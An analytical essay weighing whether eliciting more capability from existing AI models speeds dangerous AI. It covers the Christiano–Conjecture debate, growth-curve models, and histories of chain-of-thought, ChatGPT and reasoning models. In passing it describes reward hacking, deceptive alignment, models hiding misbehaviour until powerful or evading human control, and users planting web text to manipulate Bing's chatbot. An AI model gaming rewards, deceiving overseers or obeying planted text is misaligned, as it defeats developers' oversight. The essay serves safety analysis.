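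Faster progress now also needs time to be offset by slower progress later. If dangerous systems are very near, they may arrive before others would have caught up, and Christiano accepts that faster progress could then be significantly harmful. In his reply to Conjecture, he guessed that faster progress had been good on balance until around GPT-3 and probably harmful since. He thought that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its 2023 level by 2018 but would then have been advancing more slowly. Bigger training runs would already have been under way, and people would have had more time to respond. He said he might change his mind if really good safety work turned out to begin only once there were risky systems to study.

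The claim that elicitation is neglected was more plausible in 2023, before developers began to spend heavily on post-training. For Grok 4, released in 2025, xAI seems to have used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. By Christiano's rule, heavy investment lowers $r$, so his guess of 0.5 is probably too high for elicitation in general today.

Developers still neglect some areas. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop, and it made many mistakes that the company thought better prompts and easier-to-use business tools could fix. Developers had put far more work into coding agents than into tasks like shopkeeping. The jump in GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 also showed that preserving a model's reasoning better could still make an enormous difference. Such improvements are the best remaining candidates for a high $r$.

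### Is later time worth more?

Christiano expects spending on safety to rise steeply as the danger becomes more immediate. Researchers will also be able to study real failures in systems similar to the ones that worry them, instead of guessing what they will look like. He expects governments to respond mainly to what AI systems can visibly do.

He considers the objection to the policy point that the most useful policy research may come from a small group of committed people who would do it however distant the danger seemed. He finds this implausible because both the amount and the quality of that research had grown as AI improved. AI systems may also do much of the research near the end. That would make each day in that period more productive but also harder to win back, and he thinks the two effects cancel out.

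Rohin Shah, who leads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, gave a related reason in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. His original worry was that people might be unable to check the work of superhuman AI systems or follow their reasoning. He said that today's systems do not yet pose these problems, so the success of current safety methods is little evidence of how well researchers will handle them.

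If Shah is right, some of the most informative research cannot start until more capable systems exist, which supports a high $v$. But he also expects many of the underlying problems to appear early enough for researchers to make progress on them, so time now is valuable as well. He raises the possibility that an AI system would behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed at misbehaving. That would lower $v$, because an extra day spent observing the system just before that point could teach researchers very little.

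### Shah's version of the overhang argument

Shah had earlier made his own overhang argument. In December 2022, Katja Grace's AI Impacts essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without enough thought. Shah replied that, even if a slowdown were feasible, it could make a later takeover by a misaligned AI easier, because hardware and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. He compared this to an old joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

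He also feared that a slowdown would mostly restrain careful developers. For example, the public might demand limits on companies that say they are building artificial general intelligence, while companies that describe similar systems as powerful tools escape those limits.

People often cite Shah's statement alongside Christiano's, but Shah describes an overhang in hardware and algorithms, while elicitation reduces the unused ability of existing models. Eliciting more from a current model does not stop anyone from making more chips. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt the benefits of a pause, and only indirect support for extraction. He later said, in 2023, that nobody in the debate thought advancing capabilities was good in every respect. In his view, less time for safety research is a real drawback and a smaller overhang is a real benefit, and people have to weigh one against the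 other.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a more recent essay, lists overhangs as one way restraint could backfire, since they could harm a civilisation that has not adapted to them. However, its main concerns are that restraint could concentrate power or give up ground to authoritarian governments.

### Knowing what models can do, and making them do more

Christiano is confident that society should know what existing models can do, but he is much less sure that anyone should make them do more. The two claims are easy to confuse because acting on either is expected to reduce surprise, but his reasons for them differ.

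He thinks realistic improvements in people's understanding of AI capabilities could cut the overall risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" is that sharing information about capabilities does five to ten times as much good as the resulting acceleration does harm. He acknowledges that these judgements are unquantified.

He tentatively guesses that improving agents does more good than harm, but he would hesitate to speed up that work deliberately for the sake of safety, and he strongly discourages others from doing so. AI companies are already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher would add little.

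A reader of the July essay pointed out that someone could reject everything Christiano wrote about accelerating agents and still accept his case for sharing test results. Christiano agreed, and he regards the value of information and the value of better agents as separate reasons, either of which would justify publishing what evaluators learn.

The case for finding out what a model can do is strongest where even a careful developer would otherwise make a mistake. A company might believe that its model cannot distinguish a test from real use, or cannot get around human control, and design its precautions around that belief. If the belief is false, the precautions fail even if the company was sincere. Christiano thought most of the risk over the following few years would come from people being taken by surprise. Clear information also makes reckless policies harder to defend, since fewer people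 can plausibly claim that the systems are harmless.

He gives several reasons why information should speed up progress less than it improves understanding:

- It mostly informs people outside the field.
- The people pushing hardest for progress are already running short of chips, money and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm has diminishing returns.
- Recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and greater efficiency, and had depended little on a detailed picture of what models could and could not do.

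The last of these has held up less well than the others, because developers now train models extensively on particular kinds of task and can use good tests to see which kinds need work.

Christiano also thinks his position would be stronger if existing models could already transform the economy with the right scaffold, even though a small improvement could then be very dangerous. In that case, he thinks the most important thing would be to notice the overhang, slow down the development of models beyond GPT-4, and get useful work out of the relatively safe systems that already existed. On this view, finding out how much a model can do is valuable partly because it could persuade people not to build the next one.

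Learning what a model can do can't be fully separated from improving it, because someone has to elicit an ability to find out about it. The January essay relies on this overlap, since in its account RLHF would correct people's low estimates of the models through its effect on the models themselves. Many people only believe in an ability once they have used it. But an accurate published test can reduce surprise among those who read it without giving anyone a more capable system, so premise 4 is a better argument for measurement than for improvement.

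### Are agents built from readable steps safer?

Christiano was relaxed about better agents partly because he thought they were safer than larger models with the same overall ability. In 2023 agents such as AutoGPT, a model wrote a plan in English, carried out a step, read the result and wrote the next step. At each point it chose an action it predicted a person would approve of, so it would tend to avoid plans people found unacceptable.

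Nobody had to give such an agent a numerical goal, and numerical goals invite reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developer wanted. A good scaffold also lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability. Christiano thinks that the more complex the model trained as a single whole, the more likely deceptive alignment becomes, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. When people divide a task into parts they understand, they can also see more of what the system is doing and intervene at more points.

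Adding this safety benefit to the earlier sum as an extra term $s$ gives $rv - 1 + s$. At Christiano's central guess, $rv - 1$ is zero, so the answer depends on $s$. This helps explain how he could call faster AI progress in general probably harmful and still lean towards thinking better agents were good.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that developers would not build agents this way. He expected them to train agents end to end, rewarding success on a whole complicated task and leaving the model to work out its own methods. He thought this was among the worst ways to build agents, because the result would be hard to inspect or control. He said that AutoGPT did not really work, and that he knew of no fair example in which dividing a task among separate copies of a model beat a good prompt. He still agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably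 good overall.

In response, Christiano predicted that written reasoning and tools would give models a growing advantage over answering immediately, and that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference. He gave a 50% chance that dividing tasks among copies of a model, each given only part of the problem, would help about as much as step-by-step reasoning had. He thought that even models trained end to end would reason in steps that people could at least superficially follow, and would use tools made for people.

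By 2026, Christiano and Habryka had each turned out partly right. Written reasoning and tools have become central, as Christiano expected. Coding agents type commands into an ordinary terminal, and GPT-6 Astra made its book trailer in Blender. But as Habryka predicted, developers since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 have relied heavily on reinforcement learning that rewards the final result. Epoch AI attributed about half of the large gain from reasoning models to this training, so its effect was probably far from marginal.

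Human-designed scaffolds that break a task into parts have mattered less than Christiano hoped. Claude Code can delegate subtasks to separate copies of a model, but METR did not find it clearly better than a bare loop. The trained model now does most of the planning, and the scaffold mainly supplies tools and memory.

Christiano did not expect scaffolds alone to stay competitive. He proposed using them to produce better reasoning, then training the model on the results. An overseer would score each action by how sensible it looked, not by its outcome. He thought this would be about as safe as training a model to imitate good examples. Scoring only outcomes removes that protection, because an action that no overseer would approve can still score highly.

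Reward hacking also came sooner than Shah had hoped. In 2023 he thought agents might reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared, but in the 80,000 Hours interview he accepted that models already do a lot of it. He expects that training on tasks lasting up to a week or a month could teach a model to maximize its score over that period, by cheating where possible. He does not think this would by default give a model the much longer-term goals that a takeover would require.

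Therefore, $s$ depends on how a developer extracts an ability. A better scaffold, such as one with a searchable log, adds ability in a form that people can read, so part of the safety benefit remains. Reinforcement learning on outcomes stores the new behaviour in the weights, where people cannot easily inspect it, and also encourages reward hacking. For that kind of extraction, $s$ is probably negative, so speeding up does more harm than good even if half the lost time is recovered and is worth twice as much.

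## Why might extracting capabilities now increase the danger?

By Christiano's central guesses, the harms and benefits of faster elicitation cancel out, so the case for it fails if he has underestimated the harm even slightly. Conjecture thinks he underestimated it by a lot. The company published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* on 15 February 2023, a few weeks after Christiano's essay on RLHF. Andrea Miotti posted it on LessWrong with a co-author named "remember" and defended it in replies there.

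Conjecture considers it obvious that people who think unaligned AI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should not speed up public AI progress, except in extreme circumstances.

### The case against

Christiano treats the unused abilities of existing models as a supply that somebody will eventually use up. Conjecture replies that using it up just means discovering capabilities faster. It gives the example of step-by-step prompting, which it believes only a small circle knew about for a few years before developers began training models to reason that way.

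Rohin Shah asked why this counted as an objection. Christiano had never denied that closing a gap means finding capabilities sooner, and he argued that doing so has a benefit as well as a downside. Shah is right that this overlap doesn't show which is larger.

Conjecture also doubts that others would soon make the same improvements anyway. Markets become efficient only under heavy competition, and before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure. An idea that seems obvious to one person may not be obvious to others. Small contributions to progress would also add up if every safety researcher dismissed their own as too small to matter. The argument about markets was stronger in early 2023 than it is now, because developers now compete fiercely for these gains.

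In the discussion, Miotti added that early progress can determine which kind of AI people build. On this view, GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew the field towards large general-purpose language models. If those models had come later, the field might have settled on something safer, such as symbolic systems or small networks that each solve part of a problem. This is hard to test, and it has little bearing on elicitation today because the leading developers committed to large language models long ago.

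The essay's most worrying point is that nobody knows which capabilities are safe with which model. A method that is harmless with GPT-3 may be harmful with GPT-4, and once developers know about it, they will build it into every later model. Conjecture compares each advance to rolling a die that becomes more heavily weighted against us as capabilities improve. It suggests that GPT-5 with enough additions might cause a catastrophe, even if GPT-5 alone would not.

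Not knowing what is safe is also a reason to test, because a company that never looks for a dangerous ability may release a model that has it. The risk of finding a dangerous combination is a good reason to wait if nobody else would take that risk soon, or if researchers would use the extra time to learn which combinations are dangerous.

Finally, one group can advance capabilities without anyone else's agreement, so Conjecture expects it to happen more often than it should. Suppose a piece of work is in fact harmful, and each of ten groups has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

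$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

Capability work also brings far more money, prestige and publications than alignment work, so people have strong reasons to find arguments for it. Conjecture therefore wants the case for advancing capabilities to be "overwhelming", not merely convincing. It compares advancing capabilities to theft, which most people accept is sometimes necessary but only for a very good reason.

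Shah did not recognise these incentives from his own work at DeepMind and at CHAI, an academic centre for AI safety. The pressures he had felt there included discomfort at contributing to a problem that could end humanity and a social expectation to work on safety. He also disputed, at least for safety researchers, the claim that more effort had gone into arguing for capabilities than for caution. The only arguments for advancing capabilities he could think of were a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post by somebody else. Miotti answered that safety researchers are part of the wider world too, and many work at companies that build advanced AI.

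Developers' incentives are a good reason to be more skeptical of arguments that suit their business. But those incentives don't determine how much more skeptical to be, and the essay's evidence doesn't support a standard as high as "overwhelming". The exact standard matters less in practice than it seems to, because even a moderately higher one would rule out deliberate acceleration for the sake of safety, which Christiano already discourages.

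In his reply, Christiano agreed that people who worry about extinction should want a slower, smoother rollout, but he wanted them to explain their reasoning instead of "restating the conclusion louder". Miotti agreed that progress had stopped being good on balance some years earlier, but put the turning point at about GPT-2 instead of GPT-3. He was less hopeful than Christiano about how people respond to warnings, because interest in AI risk had sometimes led people to push capabilities harder. This is a problem for the idea that less surprise leads to more caution.

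### Putting numbers on the cost

Another reply under Conjecture's essay gave a simple formula for the harm that safety research does by speeding up AI as a side effect. Let $A$ be the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, $B$ how much they advance capabilities compared with working on them directly, and $C$ how much worse a month of faster AI is than a month of faster safety research is good. The harm as a share of the benefit is then

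$$A \times B \times C.$$

If $A$ is between 1% and 10%, $B$ is 10% and $C$ is 10, the harm is 1% to 10% of the benefit. The commenter thought further corrections would lower this to about 1%. The estimate depends almost entirely on $B$. The commenter believed other safety researchers would put $B$ at 100%, which makes the harm 10% to 100% of the benefit, or even at 1,000% for the best alignment work, which makes the harm one to ten times the benefit.

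Miotti replied to Christiano that side effects were not the essay's main target, and that Conjecture was more concerned about people who deliberately advance capabilities and justify it as helping alignment. For these people, $B$ is about 1 by definition, so the harm is substantial even under this fairly relaxed way of counting. They would need to show that the elicitation produces an unusually large benefit for safety.

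### Does an early gain cost more time?

Conjecture also argues that timing makes the harm worse. Progress follows an s-curve, which looks exponential until an approach stops yielding gains, so a small push early on can have large effects later. The essay illustrates this with two rising curves, one of which starts slightly ahead and reaches the first "lethal" AI much sooner.

Suppose capability doubles every $T$ months, so that $C(t) = C_0\,2^{t/T}$, and AI becomes dangerous at a threshold $K$. The curve reaches $K$ after $T\log_2(K/C_0)$ months. If an improvement multiplies capability by $b$ at any point before then, the curve reaches $K$ after

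$$T\log_2\frac{K}{bC_0} = T\log_2\frac{K}{C_0} - T\log_2 b.$$

If capability doubles every $T$ months, improving it by a factor of $b$ brings the threshold forward by $T\log_2 b$ months, regardless of when the improvement happens. With a doubling time of 12 months, a 10% improvement brings it forward by about 1.65 months.

The higher curve stays 1.65 months ahead throughout, although the absolute difference grows. When the lower curve reaches 1,000, the higher one is at 1,100. Shah pointed out in the thread that if growth is exponential, compounding doesn't add to the time lost, which is just the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress. He noted that the "small" increase in Conjecture's graph amounted to a third to a half of all the time remaining. Miotti replied that the graph came from a whiteboard sketch and was only meant to remind people that effects compound.

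In another example from Miotti, a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20% a year. Ten years from now, that investment would be worth about $12.4 billion if the discovery came today, but $5 billion if it came halfway through. Shah asked why the discovery should attract the same amount at both dates. If it instead raised total investment by 2% whenever it came, and that total began at $100 billion, it would add $2 billion now or $5 billion in five years, and both would grow to $12.4 billion by year ten. Researchers usually measure elicitation gains as multiples, so the second version, in which timing doesn't change the final amount, fits them better.

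The result changes if the growth rate itself rises with capability. The simplest case is hyperbolic growth, where $dC/dt = kC^2$. Its solution is

$$C = \frac{1}{kR},$$

where $R$ is the time left before the curve shoots up to infinity. Nothing real becomes infinite, but the formula can describe the approach to a high threshold. Multiplying $C$ by $b$ shrinks the remaining time from $R$ to $R/b$, so the loss is $R(1-1/b)$. It is larger the earlier the improvement comes.

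The table shows how many months each improvement costs. The exponential columns assume that capability doubles every 12 months.

| Time left | 10% gain, exponential | 10% gain, hyperbolic | Doubling, exponential | Doubling, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.65 | 10.9 | 12 | 60 |
| 5 years | 1.65 | 5.5 | 12 | 30 |
| 2 years | 1.65 | 2.2 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 year | 1.65 | 1.1 | 12 | 6 |

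Conjecture's claim that early gains do outsized harm requires growth that is hyperbolic or close to it. On the s-curve that its essay names, later gains do more harm. With the same initial doubling time, a 10% gain shortens the remaining time by 1.7 months when capability is at 1% of its ceiling and by about 10.5 months when it is at 80%, because by then the field would have taken much longer to make the same progress. The essay's broader conclusion still holds, since a gain shortens the remaining time on all of these curves unless others would have made it anyway.

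The harm also depends on which time is lost. A single jump skips the period in which capability would have risen from $C$ to $bC$, and progress then passes through every later level at the usual pace. An early jump therefore removes time when AI is weak, which Christiano values least. On the hyperbolic curve, a 10% gain with ten years left removes ten times as much time as the same gain with one year left, but the early gain is still less harmful if later time is more than ten times as valuable.

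### Has progress become self-reinforcing?

There was little evidence of faster-than-exponential growth in 2023, but there is more now. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) took four measures of capability and compared how well several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, predicted data they had not been fitted to. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before. The change came in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

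Reasoning training draws at least some of its improvement from abilities that the base model already had, and its arrival coincided with a steeper trend in AI capabilities. This should worry anyone who thinks of elicitation as a one-off gain. But acceleration does not have to mean hyperbolic growth, because developers who increase reinforcement learning from a very small base can make fast progress for a few years and then slow down once the easy gains are gone.

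The shape of a curve also depends on what it measures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. For example, a time horizon that doubles regularly grows exponentially, while its logarithm rises in a straight line. Shah's method avoids much of this difficulty because it counts the months the field would have needed, which doesn't require a scale of capability.

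More direct evidence comes from AI's effect on AI research, the feedback that could produce hyperbolic growth. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of progress inside Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration.

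Elicitation that makes a model a better AI researcher can raise the speed of progress as well as its level. Suppose the threshold is five years away and progress becomes permanently 10% faster. The threshold then arrives after 54.5 months instead of 60. Those 5.5 lost months are more than three times what a one-off 10% gain would take away on the exponential curve. An early increase in speed also loses more time than a late one, whatever the original curve. This is a much better argument for Conjecture's conclusion than Conjecture's graph, and it applies most to the coding and research abilities that developers already work hardest to elicit.

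Information about what works may further speed up AI development. Anthropic removed a good deal from the METR report before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). McCandlish also called the details commercially sensitive, so safety was not the only motive. But if the details would help others go faster, Christiano's expectation that information does much more for understanding than for progress holds better for test results than for methods.

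### When does closing a gap do no harm?

A researcher at OpenAI, replying to Shah in the comments on Conjecture's essay, argued that closing a gap early is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly close it anyway and doing so early has no effect on capabilities beyond that point. The second condition fails if an impressive demonstration attracts more spending, if people use the extra time with better models to find further improvements, or if the gap is the only remaining obstacle to dangerous AI.

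The researcher illustrated this with two extreme cases. If unused ability were the last obstacle to artificial general intelligence, closing the gap faster would obviously be bad. At the other extreme, artificial general intelligence is certain to arrive in $X$ years, and pressing a button produces $X/2$ years of progress at once, followed by $X/2$ years of no progress. Research would then resume where it would have been anyway, so pressing the button would not make artificial general intelligence arrive sooner, and people would have half the period to get used to the more capable systems.

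Since nobody can be sure of either condition, the researcher concluded that it was prudent to leave gaps open. Shah objected that this would forbid anything with a harmful effect, however large its benefits. The researcher then fell back on the weaker claim that the harm from lost time usually far outweighs the benefit of closing a gap. When Shah asked for an argument for this too, the researcher mainly cited the rewards for capability work and wishful thinking.

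Shah has the stronger argument here. Closing a gap is obviously good when the conditions are met, but it can still be good when they aren't. The conditions are still a useful guide. A cheap prompt that many people are about to discover comes close to meeting the first, though it may fail the second if it makes the model a better researcher. An expensive reinforcement learning run that only a few companies could attempt is less likely to meet the first, and it fails the second if its results attract more investment.

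### Alfour's alternative

Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open-source models at Conjecture, took a third position in a 2025 essay. He agrees with Christiano that unused ability is building up and that people underestimate it, but he blames the race to build new models. Most of the abilities people have found in GPT-3 were unknown when OpenAI released it, and companies now move on to the next model before they understand the current one. Far more research goes into improving the newest models than into studying old ones such as GPT-3 or Llama 2.

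Alfour sees a serious flaw in safety policies that tell a company to stop when a model reaches a certain level of ability, often called a red line. If testers have missed part of what the model can do, it may be far past the line by the time a test detects it. He thinks people tend to assume that abilities they don't know about don't exist.

Alfour also accepts Conjecture's main objection, that research on unused ability directly advances capabilities because many methods that get more out of a weak model would probably work on a stronger one. As a remedy, he imagines developers starting the next generation only when they are confident that they have got everything they can out of the current one.

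Extracting capabilities delays danger only if developers wait longer than the progress they gain. If they spend nine months studying a model before training the next one, and find improvements worth six months of progress, they reach the dangerous threshold about three months later. If they find improvements worth a year, or study the old model while training the new one, they reach it sooner. A company that waits alone also risks losing its lead to one that doesn't.

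Some readers doubted that there was a large gap between what current models do and what better elicitation could get from them. One asked for a concrete task that current models fail but could do with better elicitation, without enormous inference compute. In this reader's experience, models mostly fail because their reasoning is shallow, such as on a difficult bug in unfamiliar code. A defender replied that people in three years will know how to get much more out of models, just as people in 2025 knew more than people in 2022, so being unable to name examples in advance means little. Later results give both some support, since a better harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but competent coding harnesses have mostly tied.

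### Elicitation during a halt in training

Alfour warns that people may notice the overhang only after a pause, whether an international agreement or a technical slowdown causes it. If training new models were banned, people could still use existing ones and keep improving prompts, scaffolds and the use of inference compute. If the ban covered only the first large training run, developers could also continue reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent acceleration.

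A halt would therefore not stop capabilities from increasing, and it would have to begin early enough to leave room for what elicitation could add. On AISI's hacking tasks, moving from a small to a large token budget improves performance by about as much as 6 to 13 months of progress. If a dangerous level of hacking ability were ten months of progress beyond what models showed on the small budget, they might still reach it during a halt. A government that waited until models reached the dangerous level on ordinary tests would almost certainly act too late.

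During a halt in training, the OpenAI researcher's first extreme case could nearly come true, because unused abilities in existing models might be the main remaining route to a dangerous system. Christiano's claw-back might then come too late to help.

On the other hand, elicitation during a halt could make its end less abrupt. Suppose better methods could triple the ability of existing models, the next training run would quadruple it, and the two gains multiply. If nobody worked on elicitation during the halt, ability could rise twelvefold soon after it ended. If people did, ability would triple during the halt and rise fourfold afterwards. Ability would reach the same level either way, but elicitation would give people the length of the halt to get used to the tripled ability. This is a clear benefit if the tripled ability is safe, but if it isn't, elicitation defeats the purpose of the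 halt.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a sharp rise in capabilities after a pause is more plausible if the pause holds back one input while everything else continues at the same speed. It adds that an overhang takes time to use up. If developers needed two years to exploit the accumulated chips and methods, safety researchers would have two years to study increasingly capable systems, and those years could be among their most productive.

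Open-weight models limit what any halt can achieve. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers if someone discovers a dangerous ability in it, and Alfour hopes that governments will be able to organise such withdrawals by the time they need to. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and those people can keep improving it throughout the halt.

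## What happened when earlier gaps were closed?

Conjecture and Christiano both cite step-by-step prompting as evidence, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Since 2020, people have quickly got much more out of language models on three occasions: with step-by-step prompting, with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and 2025. If Christiano is right, each of these should have left less progress to be made later, while Conjecture's view implies that each brought dangerous systems closer.

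### Step-by-step prompting, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, published in May 2020, reported that the model failed most simple multiplication problems. But GPT-3 could often solve such problems if it wrote out the steps first. *NN Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, says users discovered this in July 2020. Some of them used GPT-3 through the text adventure game AI Dungeon 2. They staged a conversation in which a fictional character worked through the problem. Gwern says nobody predicted this before the release, but that may be true only of outsiders, since Christiano recalls that people at OpenAI discussed the idea before they trained GPT-3.

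Zachary Robertson's post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes an early use of the method. Robertson got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by using two copies of the model in AI Dungeon, one to return the first number in the list and the other to keep a running total. The setup made mistakes with larger sums. Robertson thought any patient person could reproduce the results in an hour, but had almost given up several times while looking for the right prompts. A reader who pasted in a similar opening question got little more than a suggestion to use a function called "recursive_sum()".

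Robertson called the idea "un-original", and other people were soon trying it. In February 2021, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* credited Robertson and the Twitter user KaryoKleptid with getting GPT-3 to break problems into steps. According to Gwern, GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely, and the research group EleutherAI and several academic groups later rediscovered it. The method became famous as "chain of thought" in early 2022. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the paper that popularised the method.

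This record fits Christiano's account better than Conjecture's. The method was little known for about a year and a half, whereas Conjecture says "a few years", and people outside a small circle around AI Dungeon knew about it. Christiano is right that people found it within two months of GPT-3's release. It is less clear that they found it independently, as he claims, because Robertson and KaryoKleptid both used AI Dungeon and may have got the idea from the same source.

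It is harder to tell whether the slow spread held back progress. Christiano thinks it had almost no effect on timelines, because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method did not yet work very well. He says the method became popular when Google built PaLM, a model good enough to benefit. Putting worked steps in the prompt raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 58.1%. Gwern also notes that the method seemed to work only in models with more than about 80 billion weights, and very few researchers could use a model of that size in 2020.

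Conjecture points to the large gains developers made once they began training models to reason this way. In early 2023 Christiano asked where those gains were, since he thought neither ChatGPT nor the coding models Codex and AlphaCode relied on such training. Gwern's record supports Conjecture, describing this kind of training as standard by 2023 and responsible for large improvements. But OpenAI did not release o1 until more than two and a half years after the method became famous. Other obstacles, such as weaker base models, were probably more important than not knowing about it.

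How surprised people were depended on where they got their information. Matuschak treats the episode as a warning that nobody may be able to evaluate a model reliably before its release, because a public model turned out to be much more capable than people had thought. The warning is fair, but the discovery took 19 months to reach people who relied on academic papers, while enthusiasts knew within two months. Many general readers may have first heard the story in April 2026, when Alex Reisner wrote in *The Atlantic* that gamers on the forum 4chan had invented AI "reasoning" by accident.

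### ChatGPT, 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, developers had been using similar models for months. One was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on examples of good answers. ChatGPT added training for conversation, including RLHF, and a free website that anyone could use, so it closed a gap in everyday use as well as one in elicitation.

Christiano and Habryka argued about which of these mattered more in the comments on Christiano's 2023 essay on RLHF. Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved significantly since GPT-3, and that RLHF added only a modest amount to what fine-tuning on examples could do. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had built it for ordinary users and made it easy to try, when most people had not noticed how good language models had become.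 Another reader credited the free chat window. A third had tested text-davinci-002 as a conversational partner and found it unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, also known as Sydney, is weak evidence about the importance of RLHF because it differed from other models in several ways. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and considered the result commercially useless, which suggested that RLHF had been essential. Other readers pointed out that Microsoft might have trained it badly, since Sydney often repeated itself, unlike older models without RLHF. Sydney also searched the web, so users could manipulate it by planting text for it to find.

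The public was surprised. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. The uptake also shocked OpenAI, even though the company knew the model well. Christiano thought people would soon have discovered their mistake about language models anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

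To estimate how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive because of ChatGPT, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, largely because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this unreasonable because, if every important event in AI were credited with an effect that large, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment. He also thought that much of the money would have come anyway, so it was better to ask how much of it had come earlier, and how much earlier.

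Habryka then explained his calculation. He estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion and thought it could vary by about 50% from year to year. He attributed half of that variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, to how well particular products did. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that half, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

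Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. On that definition, $10 billion was an increase of only 2% to 5%, and he was probably happy to accept it. He even supplied an argument in Habryka's favour. Independent effects combine through their squares, so a hundred separate events could each move investment by $10 billion and together produce a standard deviation of only $100 billion:

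$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100.$$

The two still disagreed about what the money would do. Christiano guessed that a 2% to 5% increase would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have slowed timelines by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka thought this money would go more directly into building artificial general intelligence than most AI investment does, making it three to five times as harmful per dollar. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, and he estimated a delay of 8 to 16 weeks if it had not been released.

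The multiplier accounts for much of the difference between Christiano's estimate and Habryka's. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, which overlaps with Habryka's range. Another reader thought the investment figures were far too high and guessed that the major companies would spend a combined $50 billion or so. A lower total matters less than it seems to, because ChatGPT's share would still be 2% to 5% by Habryka's percentages.

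Christiano's estimate of a 1 to 4 week loss looks low given his central guess for claw-back, which is that slower progress later gives back 50% of the time. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought the public's discovery forward by those 15 weeks, a 50% claw-back leaves a loss of about 7.5 weeks, close to the bottom of Habryka's range. A loss of only 1 to 4 weeks would require a claw-back of 73% to 93%, which is possible but well above his central guess.

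Habryka worried most about the number of companies joining the race, which neither estimate in weeks includes. He thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and that governments would find it harder to regulate AI once two such large companies had committed to it. Somebody replied that large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and that sudden breakthroughs might also increase public support for regulation.

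They also disagreed about whether anyone else would have built something similar. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic was the only other capabilities company to have set up its own RLHF training, and that many of its staff had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety research. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have decided against it if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation.

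### Reasoning models, 2024 and 2025

Before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, long written reasoning was unreliable because a model could make an early mistake and never go back to it. Reinforcement learning made o1 better at correcting its mistakes, so extra thinking time improved its answers. According to *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026), the idea behind o1 had been developing for four years, though many people thought the model had learned to reason overnight.

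The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. It made the weights public and let users read the model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI had kept its model's reasoning hidden. Labourdette's *The machine that writes to itself* describes how R1 learned to write more on harder problems and to go back and check doubtful results, although DeepSeek rewarded only the final outcome. DeepSeek's researchers were surprised when these corrections appeared, and called it an "aha moment". It also surprised investors that a company could match the American models so cheaply and give the result away, and Nvidia's share price fell by 17%.

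The method therefore stayed exclusive for only a few months. This supports Christiano's view that somebody else usually makes an improvement before long. But DeepSeek already knew from o1 that long reasoning could work, which may have been the most useful thing it could learn. So R1's release date doesn't show how long DeepSeek would have taken without o1.

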